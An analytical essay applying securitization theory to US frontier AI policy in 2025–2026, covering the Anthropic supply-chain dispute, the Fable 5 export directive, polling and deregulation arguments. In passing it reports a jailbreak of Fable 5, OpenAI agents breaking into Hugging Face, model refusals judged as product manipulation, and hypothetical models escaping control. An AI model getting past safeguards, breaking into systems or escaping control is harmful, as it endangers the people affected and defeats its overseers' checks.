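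Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She thought officials' conduct contradicted any real fear of sabotage, since the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after announcing the ban and told it "we are very close here". She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process before imposing the penalty.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military technology during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's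 models in that war even after the talks had collapsed.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. He thought Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send out software updates.

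Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, it should also mean something hostile or deceptive. Otherwise, the government could apply the label to any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply chain risk.

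The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the statutes are worded differently and the Washington judges said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of the one before her. They do disagree about motive. Lin found that officials were retaliating for speech, while the Washington majority found that a contract dispute had caused the break, noting that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy about AI safety. Neither court described a threat to national survival. Even on the account more favourable to the government, the danger was that Claude might refuse to do something the Pentagon considered necessary.

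On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, including by the full court. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers practically every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on.

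Lin ruled that the government-wide ban and the boycott of contractors went beyond the law, so they meet the test for extraordinary measures. The surviving designation is less clear. Hegseth invoked an urgent national security interest to skip the notice and response that the statute normally provides for, and the appeals court accepted that. He bypassed the ordinary procedure, but he used an exception that Congress had written into it. If the majority's reading stands, later governments will be able to do the same to other companies without taking any legally extraordinary step.

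### An early look for the government

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", asking developers to let the government examine certain models before anyone else outside the company does. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The government has thirty days for its examination, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, and the order explicitly rejects a licensing system.

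Much of the official concern came from Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding software flaws to release generally. Anthropic gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. In May, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

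A voluntary scheme needs no new legal power, and this one belongs under risk, as the British institute's tests do. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, went further in one respect by using the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. The 2026 order is unusual for its secrecy, since nobody outside the process can see which abilities make a model dangerous enough to qualify. People normally know what a regulation covers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is a published law that sets out when officials may demand access to a model.

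It is also uncertain how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation before a major launch. A company that wants federal contracts, or wants to avoid Anthropic's experience, has good reason to cooperate. Still, the order itself doesn't meet the measures test, because any developer can legally refuse.

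### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model, on 9 June 2026, a week after the order. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter directing it to suspend all access to both models "by any foreign national". The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Lutnick used export controls. His letter referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, a phrase from the 2018 law behind the chip rules. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country, so the directive could apply to foreigners in the United States. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it had done with Nvidia in August 2022. But export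 law developed around goods and technical information carried or sent abroad, so it is awkward to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use over the internet.

The immediate concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Officials believed somebody had found one for Fable 5 and that adversaries might exploit it. According to Anthropic's statement, they gave the company no evidence or details. The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted the government. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

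Anthropic then suspended access to the model for all users. A developer may know a customer's billing address, but it usually doesn't know the citizenship of the customer's employees. A hospital in Ohio, for example, might have a Canadian pharmacist who uses the same account as her American colleagues. Suspending everyone's access avoided the risk of accidentally violating the directive, which was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans.

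Shortly afterwards, Amodei and other AI executives met Trump and European leaders at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Trump then said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI reports that the leaders had not discussed the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive on it.

Access to Fable 5 later returned, but the terms are less clear than those of the suspension. The most concrete arrangement RUSI mentions is a framework the White House and Anthropic were developing to assess how severe a model's flaws are. It would directly address their original disagreement over whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify a shutdown, but it would not by itself settle who may order one. According to the Cairo Review, cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials had improvised the whole process.

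Trump's statement also did not settle Anthropic's standing with the rest of the government. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Michael wrote on X in early September that the company was still a supply chain risk. He repeated this on television in November. The directive and the Pentagon's designation were separate measures from separate departments, and the president's remark did not legally withdraw either.

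RUSI treats the directive and the June order together as the clearest signs yet that the government is securitizing frontier AI, but the four tests give a more mixed result.

Lutnick had the authority to make a security claim, and he named a danger, a product flaw that adversaries might exploit. But as far as is known, he did not write that the country's survival depended on fixing the flaw, so his claim passes the claim test only in part. It could have become existential if officials had argued, for instance, that a jailbroken Fable 5 would let an enemy shut down the power grid.

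Acceptance is even harder to find. Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress, so the enabling audience was tiny. Anthropic disputed the reasons but obeyed under threat of penalties, so its obedience is poor evidence of agreement. Trump's acceptance probably mattered most, because he could have overruled his commerce secretary at any time. He let the directive stand for a while and then said the threat had passed.

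The case is strongest on the measures test. Ten days before the directive, the White House had stated in a published order that developers did not need permission to release a model. Then, without a public rule or published evidence, the government stopped a model that its developer had already released. Lutnick may well have had the legal power to do this, since no court has ruled on the directive as one did on the Pentagon's ban. But he bypassed the procedure the administration had just announced for this kind of model.

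Whether the claim led to the measure is the most uncertain part. The simplest explanation is that officials heard about a dangerous flaw and reacted quickly, which fits the timing and the inclusion of Mythos 5, the more capable model. But the government had been fighting Anthropic for months, and RUSI sees the episode partly as singling out one company to show the others what Washington can do. A ban on foreigners was also a strange remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The ban makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments, or if export control was the fastest legal tool available.

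Technical evidence about the jailbreak would help decide between these explanations by showing whether a careful official could have considered it an emergency. The security explanation would become much stronger if a competitor of Anthropic released a model with a similar flaw and the government treated it the same way.

On present evidence, the Fable 5 directive was a securitizing move and an extraordinary measure, but not a completed securitization. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde assumed that an actor needs an audience's acceptance before it can break the rules. Here an official could act first because Congress had long ago given his department broad powers, and the argument about whether the danger was real came afterwards.

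### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, wherever the law allows. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on the technology. Its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the country's spy agencies as director of national intelligence. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders include Michael from the Pentagon and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

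The Force is a committee with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and whether the government could respond better with the powers it already has. Asianet Newsable reports that, at the first meeting, the Force set up groups on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a presidential science council under David Sacks took on a study of the risks.

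Trump needed no special legal power to organize his own advisers, and he gave them none. In his announcement, he spoke of keeping America ahead in superintelligence and improving the lives of Americans. Clayton was more direct, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports. His claim is about competition and leaves the audience to imagine what coming second would mean.

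The Force is not an extraordinary measure, for the same reason that a new commission or strategy would not be. Bigo would probably pay more attention to the choice of chairman. Trump chose the head of the intelligence services over his science adviser or the Commerce Department. Intelligence officers are trained to look for adversaries, and a committee they lead may find more of them. But the membership is mixed, and the Force plans to consult consumers and religious groups as well as AI companies. Its report, due in early February 2027, will be better evidence than its name of whether it treats AI mainly as a threat.

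### What the government has not done

American leaders have mostly asked frontier AI companies for promises. If they believed that national survival depended on controlling the technology, one would expect them to impose rules on every company that builds it. On the same day as his order on terminology, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

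He had already rejected binding rules. Earlier in September, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* observes that the administration does not present the Force as a regulator either. Officials still cite the rivalry with China to justify this, as Sacks did in 2025.

The government has used compulsion against one American developer twice in four months, while relying on voluntary cooperation from the industry as a whole. A law requiring every developer to fix serious jailbreaks before releasing a model would depart less from ordinary politics than the Fable 5 directive did, because Congress would debate it and companies would know the rules in advance. It would also cover future dangerous models from any developer.

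One explanation is that officials don't really believe the danger is existential. Another is that they do, but think discretion serves them better than legislation. A president who can act by letter has little reason to ask Congress for a statute that would also bind him. Both explanations fit the record, and each may be true of different people in the same administration.

### What would make a government take over a lab?

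No American government has nationalized an AI developer in the strict sense of taking ownership of the company. The Cairo Review argues that ownership matters less than who controls access to a model, decides when to release it and has final authority over its use. A government can acquire much of that control while private shareholders still own the company.

The article describes a staged process. It starts with visibility, when developers report what they are building and let officials test it. Next, the government requires its approval for some training runs or releases. In the third stage, it draws companies into classified work and gives them priority access to chips and electricity. Government ownership becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes. The June order belongs to the first stage, and the Fable 5 directive briefly reached the second. Some elements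 of the third stage already exist, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use commercial models on classified networks.

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington further:

- a model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance in hacking or biology
- the government learns of a major advance too late, or cannot evaluate it independently
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
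- a rival makes a breakthrough or joins its best models to its military in a threatening way

The list is plausible, but these triggers can't be sufficient by themselves, because some have at least partly occurred without a government takeover. Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the military used Claude in a war while trying to remove it from its own systems.

The Anthropic dispute suggests why the government has not nationalized a developer. Hegseth considered compelling the company to supply Claude but chose to exclude it, having said that other vendors would accept his terms. A government with several suppliers has little reason to seize one of them. That would change if one company were far ahead of the rest, its model were essential to the armed forces, and it still refused the government's terms, because excluding it would then hurt the Pentagon more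 than the company. Competition among American developers therefore protects them from nationalization, and a developer that built superintelligence well before anyone else would lose that protection.

Officials might also take over a developer's data centres if one of its models escaped control and caused mass deaths, because they would no longer trust the developer's staff to run them safely. They would be acting against the technology rather than trying to use it, and the public would probably accept that more readily than a seizure to win a contract dispute.

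The law would be an obstacle in either case. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, so buying it at the market price would be one of the largest purchases any government has made.

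A government takeover would also be difficult in practice. Much of a developer's value lies in its researchers, who can resign, and the government would have to untangle contracts with cloud providers, chipmakers and thousands of business customers. According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese government faces a version of the same problem. It has far more power over private companies, but a takeover could drive away engineers and slow the work the government wanted to control, so it prefers to steer its labs through planning, data rules and access to computing power.

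The American government is more likely to take a partial stake in an AI developer than full ownership. It took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Trump has expressed interest in stakes in AI developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets the draft as contingency planning and predicts that developers will come to resemble defence contractors, private companies that depend heavily on the state and give it priority in a crisis. That forecast fits what has happened so far, because the government has repeatedly put pressure on a developer without owning it.

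## Have the public, Congress and the industry accepted the case?

The audience for a security claim depends on what the speaker wants to do. An export order like the one against Fable 5 needs only cooperative officials and, if the company sues, a court's approval. A statute needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and most bills need sixty votes in the Senate. A national programme to build superintelligence would also need voters willing to pay for it for years and engineers willing to work on it.

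### What Americans think about China

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) is the best evidence that the public accepts the race. In spring 2025, 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI from 0 to 10. About 37% chose 10, which meant "critical to U.S. national interest", and 72% chose 6 or higher. They gave almost identical answers when asked how much a Chinese lead would concern them. RAND interpreted the results as strong public agreement with the administration's claim that the United States must win the race.

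That reading goes too far, because the questions mentioned no trade-offs. A respondent could give American leadership a 10 and still oppose giving up any safety rule for it. Concern about a Chinese lead also hardly varied with people's familiarity with AI, so RAND itself suspects that the answers reflect feelings about China in general.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reports less public enthusiasm. In that survey, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans chose one of the top two answers more often than Democrats (54% to 34%), and people over 64 more often than those under 30 (56% to 26%). The scales differ too much to show that opinion has changed since RAND's survey.

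Pew also asked Americans which country was ahead, and 36% named China, 12% named the United States, and a third were unsure. Fewer than half consider the lead very important. These answers are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that national survival depends on being first.

People worry more readily about what a hostile government might do with AI. ARI (2025), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, polled about 2,000 people in February 2025. It found that 46% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that China's progress in AI could threaten national security. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought a foreign government was at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within twenty years. Gallup ran that poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by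 Eric Schmidt, so the sponsors of both polls had an interest in the subject.

Fear of foreign enemies does not necessarily make people want less regulation. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026 and found that 83% were very or somewhat concerned that adversaries, terrorists or criminals would exploit advanced AI, while 77% supported a plan for the federal government to test models before release. Respondents were told that Trump was considering the plan, which probably raised support.

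### What they think about the technology

Many Americans also regard AI itself as a threat to survival. Politico polled 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Trump's voters and his opponents gave similar answers. The poll followed a week of news about Anthropic employees who warned that AI could kill everyone, so some of the alarm may fade.

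Later that month the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said it of competing with China.

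### When people have to choose

Opponents of regulation argue that strict rules would let China take the lead, and several pollsters have asked voters about a version of that choice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a poll for Fox News. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes another by Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works. Politico asked about a pause and then about falling behind, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary of the second result.

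| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 ​– Balara | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Change Research, April 2026 – Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 – The Blaze | 2,064 adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
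| Politico, September 2026 – Goddard | The same adults | Whether slowing down is acceptable if the country might fall behind | Split |

The Fox News result probably overstates support for caution, since few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose being careful. The Change Research question is fairer because it mentions the downside of caution, which most voters still accepted. Politico's respondents were less sure once they had to consider falling behind. The race argument therefore does sway some people, but none of these polls found a clear majority for going faster.

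Voters want both slower AI development and a lead over China. Swartz reports that in March 2025 most voters wanted stricter rules at home, and most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which drew on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted AI to develop more slowly but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These goals are compatible if chip controls can hold China back or if China can be persuaded to slow down too. Otherwise one goal has to take priority, and politicians have considerable freedom to decide which.

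The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a cross-national study published in July 2026, found that citizens of very different countries favoured safety over innovation and international over national governance. It also reports that people who considered AI riskier supported safety rules more strongly.

### Does talk of a race change minds?

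Ordinary polls cannot show whether security language persuades anyone, because people who already fear China may be more receptive to it. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to receive different messages.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the first well-known one in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. All 2,000 American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups read a short news article:

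- a National Security Council official saying that the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking giving a similar warning and calling for AI to serve all of humanity

All respondents then rated how much they agreed with two policies. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05, so a person's support for one policy barely predicted their support for the other.

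The official's appeal to stay ahead had no detectable effect. Only Musk's warning had one, reducing agreement with military investment by a reported 27%. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that 12% to 14% of each group did not answer the investment question and that the messages did not change that share, which gives some reassurance about the method.

Hawking also warned of catastrophic war but had no clear effect, so the experiment does not show that warnings about a race persuade people better than calls to win it. The articles varied the speaker as well as the argument, so Musk's name may explain some of his article's effect. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured what further arguments add once people have heard of the race, not the effect of the race claim itself.

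Public opinion has also changed a great deal since then. Respondents in that survey put the chance of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, the same as for synthetic biology and lower than for the other thirteen global risks listed. No recent published experiment appears to have repeated the test on frontier AI while varying the race wording, which is a serious gap given how much politicians rely on that wording.

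Gallup came closest to measuring whether the public accepts the case in 2025, when it asked 3,128 adults about weapons that use AI. Strong support for building them rose by 13 points, to 25%, if other nations built them first, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup appears to have used a follow-up question rather than a randomized comparison. People may also accept an arms race in weapons without accepting one in chatbots.

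### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Congress faced the race argument most directly in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to get this moratorium through the Senate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that he had warned against "European-style regulations" when he announced a May hearing on the AI race. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

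The opposition was weaker than the vote suggests. Once the measure was clearly going to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many senators also objected for reasons unrelated to China. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, wanted to preserve state laws that protected children and musicians. Maria Cantwell also fought the moratorium, although she had described AI development as a race herself. Senators could therefore believe in the race and still oppose the moratorium that Cruz used it to justify.

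The defeat is still informative because the request was fairly modest. Congress often overrides state law, so the moratorium would not have counted as an extraordinary measure, yet the race argument was too weak to get even that passed. Trump then turned to an audience he controlled, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although such an order cannot repeal them.

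Congress has not been much more receptive to warnings about the technology. In September 2026 Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required AI companies to install a kill switch for systems that escape control, Mint reports. He objected to regulating a whole industry in that way.

### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours who wants much stricter rules on AI, says they will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. AI was a campaign issue. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial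 or a major factor in their vote.

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over regulation. Leading the Future, whose funders included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules. Transformer reports that it had promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Public First, backed in part by Anthropic, wanted stricter rules.

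| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Notable result | Helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary | Helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's account, and the win rates are weak evidence of who persuaded voters, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. It often lost when it took risks. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs were defeated. The most expensive loss was Senator Darline Graham's, in a state Trump had won by 18 points, after industry-linked groups had spent more than $4 million on her.

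Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, read the election results as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. But it was also a strong year for Democrats nationally, and Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned on unease about data centres, which is more a local grievance than a judgement on rivalry with China. Voters also did not clearly prefer the Democrats on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican advantage in a September poll. The AP-NORC poll that month found the parties almost level, with 39% of adults trusting neither.

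The new Congress may be most willing to pass measures that serve both AI safety and rivalry with China. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support forcing companies to protect their model weights, tightening export controls and pursuing chip smugglers. He is less certain about whistleblower protections or mandatory incident reporting. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Wiblin doubts that rules strong enough to slow the industry could get that many votes. This is one commentator's forecast, made before the new members had cast a vote.

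### An industry that disagrees with itself

Companies are an unusual audience for the security case because many of them helped make it, and they accept it selectively. Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is China winning "global dominance", and he uses this danger to argue against safety rules. Anthropic also warns about China, but it supports both chip controls and stricter domestic rules. According to Transformer, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has joined Nvidia in resisting stronger export controls.

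The leading developers moved further from the race argument in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. OpenAI remained divided. Its president had helped to fund Leading the Future, but he backed out of a further $25 million donation that month. Each company can agree in principle while waiting for the others to act, so their conduct will be better evidence than their statements.

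Advocates of regulation have also adopted the language of security. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that weak federal oversight of AI companies and the foreign nationals they employ was "a national security threat". She has also called for scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with a customer in Singapore. Nvidia says these were ordinary business and involved no information relevant to national security. A company that has benefited from presenting AI as a security matter cannot easily stop others from presenting its staff and customers as security risks.

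Employees matter because a developer cannot train a model without them. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The best-known recent dissenter is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the danger to humanity. Wiblin thinks his resignation and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. But people who resign or sign letters hold unusually strong views, so they are a poor guide to what most of their colleagues believe.

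### What acceptance explains

Most Americans accept that China could use AI against them, and most think AI itself could be catastrophic, but neither belief has led them to conclude that the country must develop AI faster and with fewer rules. The Copenhagen School usually describes an audience as accepting or rejecting a securitizing move, but an audience can also accept the threat and draw the opposite conclusion about what to do. Researchers therefore need to test acceptance separately for each measure. The public would probably accept chip controls, whereas the moratorium failed in the Senate, and nobody asked voters about the Fable 5 directive.

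This record supports the theory's emphasis on acceptance only where somebody had the power to refuse. Trump continued to reject binding rules although 67% of adults disapproved of how he handled AI. Officials carried out his decisions, but obedience from subordinates is poor evidence of acceptance. Acceptance explains the defeat of the moratorium better than it explains the executive's unilateral actions.

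The public's fear of the technology could still support a different securitization, with humanity as the referent object and the developers as the source of danger. Wiblin expects that after a shocking enough incident, many voters would want the government to obstruct AI companies, and campaigners would rally behind a ban on superintelligence. We cannot tell from present polls how far people would go. Someone who supports a pause or compulsory testing is asking for a law, which is ordinary politics, and none of these questions covered whether the government should break its own rules to stop AI.

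## What does security treatment gain and cost, and when is it justified?

Voter support is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify an emergency measure. Judging one requires estimating both the danger and the harm the measure itself would do. In frontier AI, politicians point to China to defend both government protection and a race, but the strongest arguments for protection and against a race often concern different policies.

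### Why a lab cannot protect itself

The strongest argument for treating AI developers as a security matter is the risk of theft. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the labs still operate like ordinary technology companies although foreign intelligence services target them. He cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. The report also described a way to reconstruct a small model's design from its hardware's electricity use alone.

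An intelligence service can try many routes at once. Lohn (2026) told the congressional commission on China that hacking is one of several ways Beijing acquires American technology. It also buys data from vendors and intercepts data in transit. A company with excellent network security would still be exposed to a bribed employee or a tampered component.

Governments have powers that no company has. They can find out what a foreign intelligence service is planning, investigate the backgrounds of people who handle secrets, and prosecute spies. The think tank IAPS (2025) advised the government to use these powers to prevent AI from being stolen or tampered with.

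A developer also has too little reason to pay for enough protection. If thieves copy its model weights, the developer loses some business, but the public suffers most of the harm from the thieves' use of the model. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) therefore want the federal government to treat the security of frontier labs as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

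Arnold would match protection to each model's risk. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, while developers of intermediate-risk models would have to evaluate their safety and keep the weights secret. The riskiest models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, and the government would treat the models as state secrets.

He has better evidence that the labs are vulnerable than that anyone has stolen weights. He thinks Chinese intelligence probably has access to weights already, but the prosecution he cites concerned other secrets. The benefit of protection also depends on how soon everyone else will have an equally capable model. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that in June 2026 the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models capable of serious hacking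 were months away from wide availability. If so, guarding today's weights delays attackers by months, and defenders could use that time to repair hospitals' and water companies' systems. The case for protection is strongest for a model far ahead of anything the public can download.

### Does removing rules make a country safer?

Protecting a lab from spies does not require freeing it from safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes the belief that it is worth giving up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In a race, anything that slows one runner helps the other, so a safety rule looks like a gift to China. Abiri thinks this turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into tests of patriotism. He accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He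 identifies three assumptions that must all hold:

- Durable lead: a burst of deregulated speed can create a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
- Low drag: safety rules cause delays or costs large enough to matter, so removing them gives a meaningful boost. The name is confusing, because the assumption is that rules cause considerable drag.
- Net security benefit: reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

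Abiri cites a popular public ranking of chatbots as evidence against a durable American lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But a test stops showing differences between the best models once they all score close to full marks. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month average lag suggests that American companies keep renewing their lead as Chinese companies catch up with older models.

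A temporary lead may also be worth having. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China so that it has more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Their argument is a good reply to Abiri's first point, but it mainly supports chip controls and better security. As with Aschenbrenner's plan, the extra time helps only if somebody uses it for safety work, which is less likely once the government has removed the rules that required that work.

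Abiri addresses regulatory drag with examples of rules that saved time. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut authorization time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms introduced fixed deadlines and fees to pay for reviews. These examples compare good rules with slower ones, so they do not show that a company moves faster under good rules than under none.

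Abiri concedes that badly designed rules cause harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion a year. He also mentions, as evidence that China regulates AI too, that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. That example helps his opponents, because a delay of that length would use up most of a seven-month lead. He establishes that safety rules can impose little burden, which is enough to defeat a blanket argument against them, but Congress would still have to ask how long companies would need to comply with each rule.

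The disagreement over net benefit is harder to settle. Abiri argues that hasty deployment helps hackers and propagandists now, could soon put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and may eventually produce systems nobody controls. If AI capabilities spread within months, a country that races to build a dangerous model soon faces others with the same capabilities. But Abiri allows that accepting these risks might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, so his conclusion depends on rejecting that possibility.

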